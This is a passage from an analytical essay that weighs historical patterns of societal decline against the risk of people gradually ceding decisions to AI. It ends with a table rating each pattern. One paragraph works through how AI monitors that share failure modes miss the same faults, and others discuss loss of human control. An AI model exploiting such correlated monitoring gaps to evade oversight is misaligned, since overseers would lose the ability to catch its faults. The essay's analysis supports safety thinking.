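Slow historical threats usually outlasted the people who first faced them. AI may change institutions within years, so today's decision-makers will probably live with the results, and people who remember the old institutions will still be alive to object. But political reform is slow even when people want it. Britain passed the Reform Act 13 years after Peterloo, and took another 15 to limit the working day of women and young people in textile mills to ten hours. If AI progress doubles in speed, a change that reformers expected to take 20 years would take ten, and their response might arrive after the change is complete.

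The warnings are also unusually early and explicit. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. Today the developers themselves give warnings, and news organisations report them quickly, as Scripps News did in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) on the day METR published its findings. A company's warning about its own product deserves some extra weight because it could hurt sales, and some suspicion because it also advertises the product's power. A threshold that a company sets in advance is more useful than such warnings. Koçi Bey could complain to the sultan that standards had slipped, but nobody had written down beforehand what would count as decline. Even a good threshold needs someone outside the company who can check whether it has been crossed.

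Many losses of human influence to AI would feel like gains, whereas a failed harvest rarely does. A manager who lets AI choose the suppliers, for example, saves time that same afternoon. The closest historical parallel is the US Forest Service, which seemed to succeed at putting out fires for many years before large fires exposed the problem. A government that gradually stopped making its own decisions might run well for decades and never get such a warning.

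The threat is also worldwide. The Pueblo farmers who left the Four Corners had somewhere to go, and Rome's eastern provinces survived the fall of the western ones. If every large economy came to depend on AI in the same way, there might be no outside society to help or to copy. That is not inevitable, because countries may regulate AI differently. If one country left more decisions to people, others could see what it gave up by doing so.

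Finally, AI differs from a threat like salt in the soil because it can also help people keep better records. It could track slow trends that people miss, make administration affordable and check other AI systems for faults. This is the best reason to doubt that the past is a good guide. How much protection it offers depends on whether the checking systems make the same mistakes as the systems they check. If one AI monitor catches 90 percent of 1,000 faults, it misses 100. Adding a second monitor that is equally good and fails independently would leave 10 undetected, but adding one that fails in exactly the same cases would still leave 100. Systems from the same company that were trained on similar data are likely to fall in between.

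### Pattern by pattern

| Pattern | Support from history | Evidence on AI so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False analogy | Good, but mainly for the first generation | Some experts underestimated the pace, then corrected themselves | Likely early on, and fixable |
| Creeping normalcy | Weak; shifting baselines have better support | Public concern rose between 2021 and 2025 | Unlikely now, more likely once a generation has grown up with AI |
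| Distant managers | Moderate | Companies hold key evidence; outside reviewers see some of it | Happening in reverse: managers know and the public does not |
| Concentrated gains | Good | Revenue is soaring, and a company that urged a slowdown sped up | Already happening |
| Elite insulation | Moderate | Owners would gain first, but some say they fear losing control too | Partly repeated |
| Sunk costs | Weak to moderate | Little direct evidence; late regulation would cost more | Uncertain |
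| Diminishing returns on complexity | Moderate and disputed | Research sped up at one company, with no significant change at another | Probably postponed, with dependence on AI as the greater danger |
| Lost response capacity | Fairly good for some states, poor for whole populations | Monitoring has gaps, but outside scrutiny is growing | Not yet happening on a large scale, but the most serious if it does |
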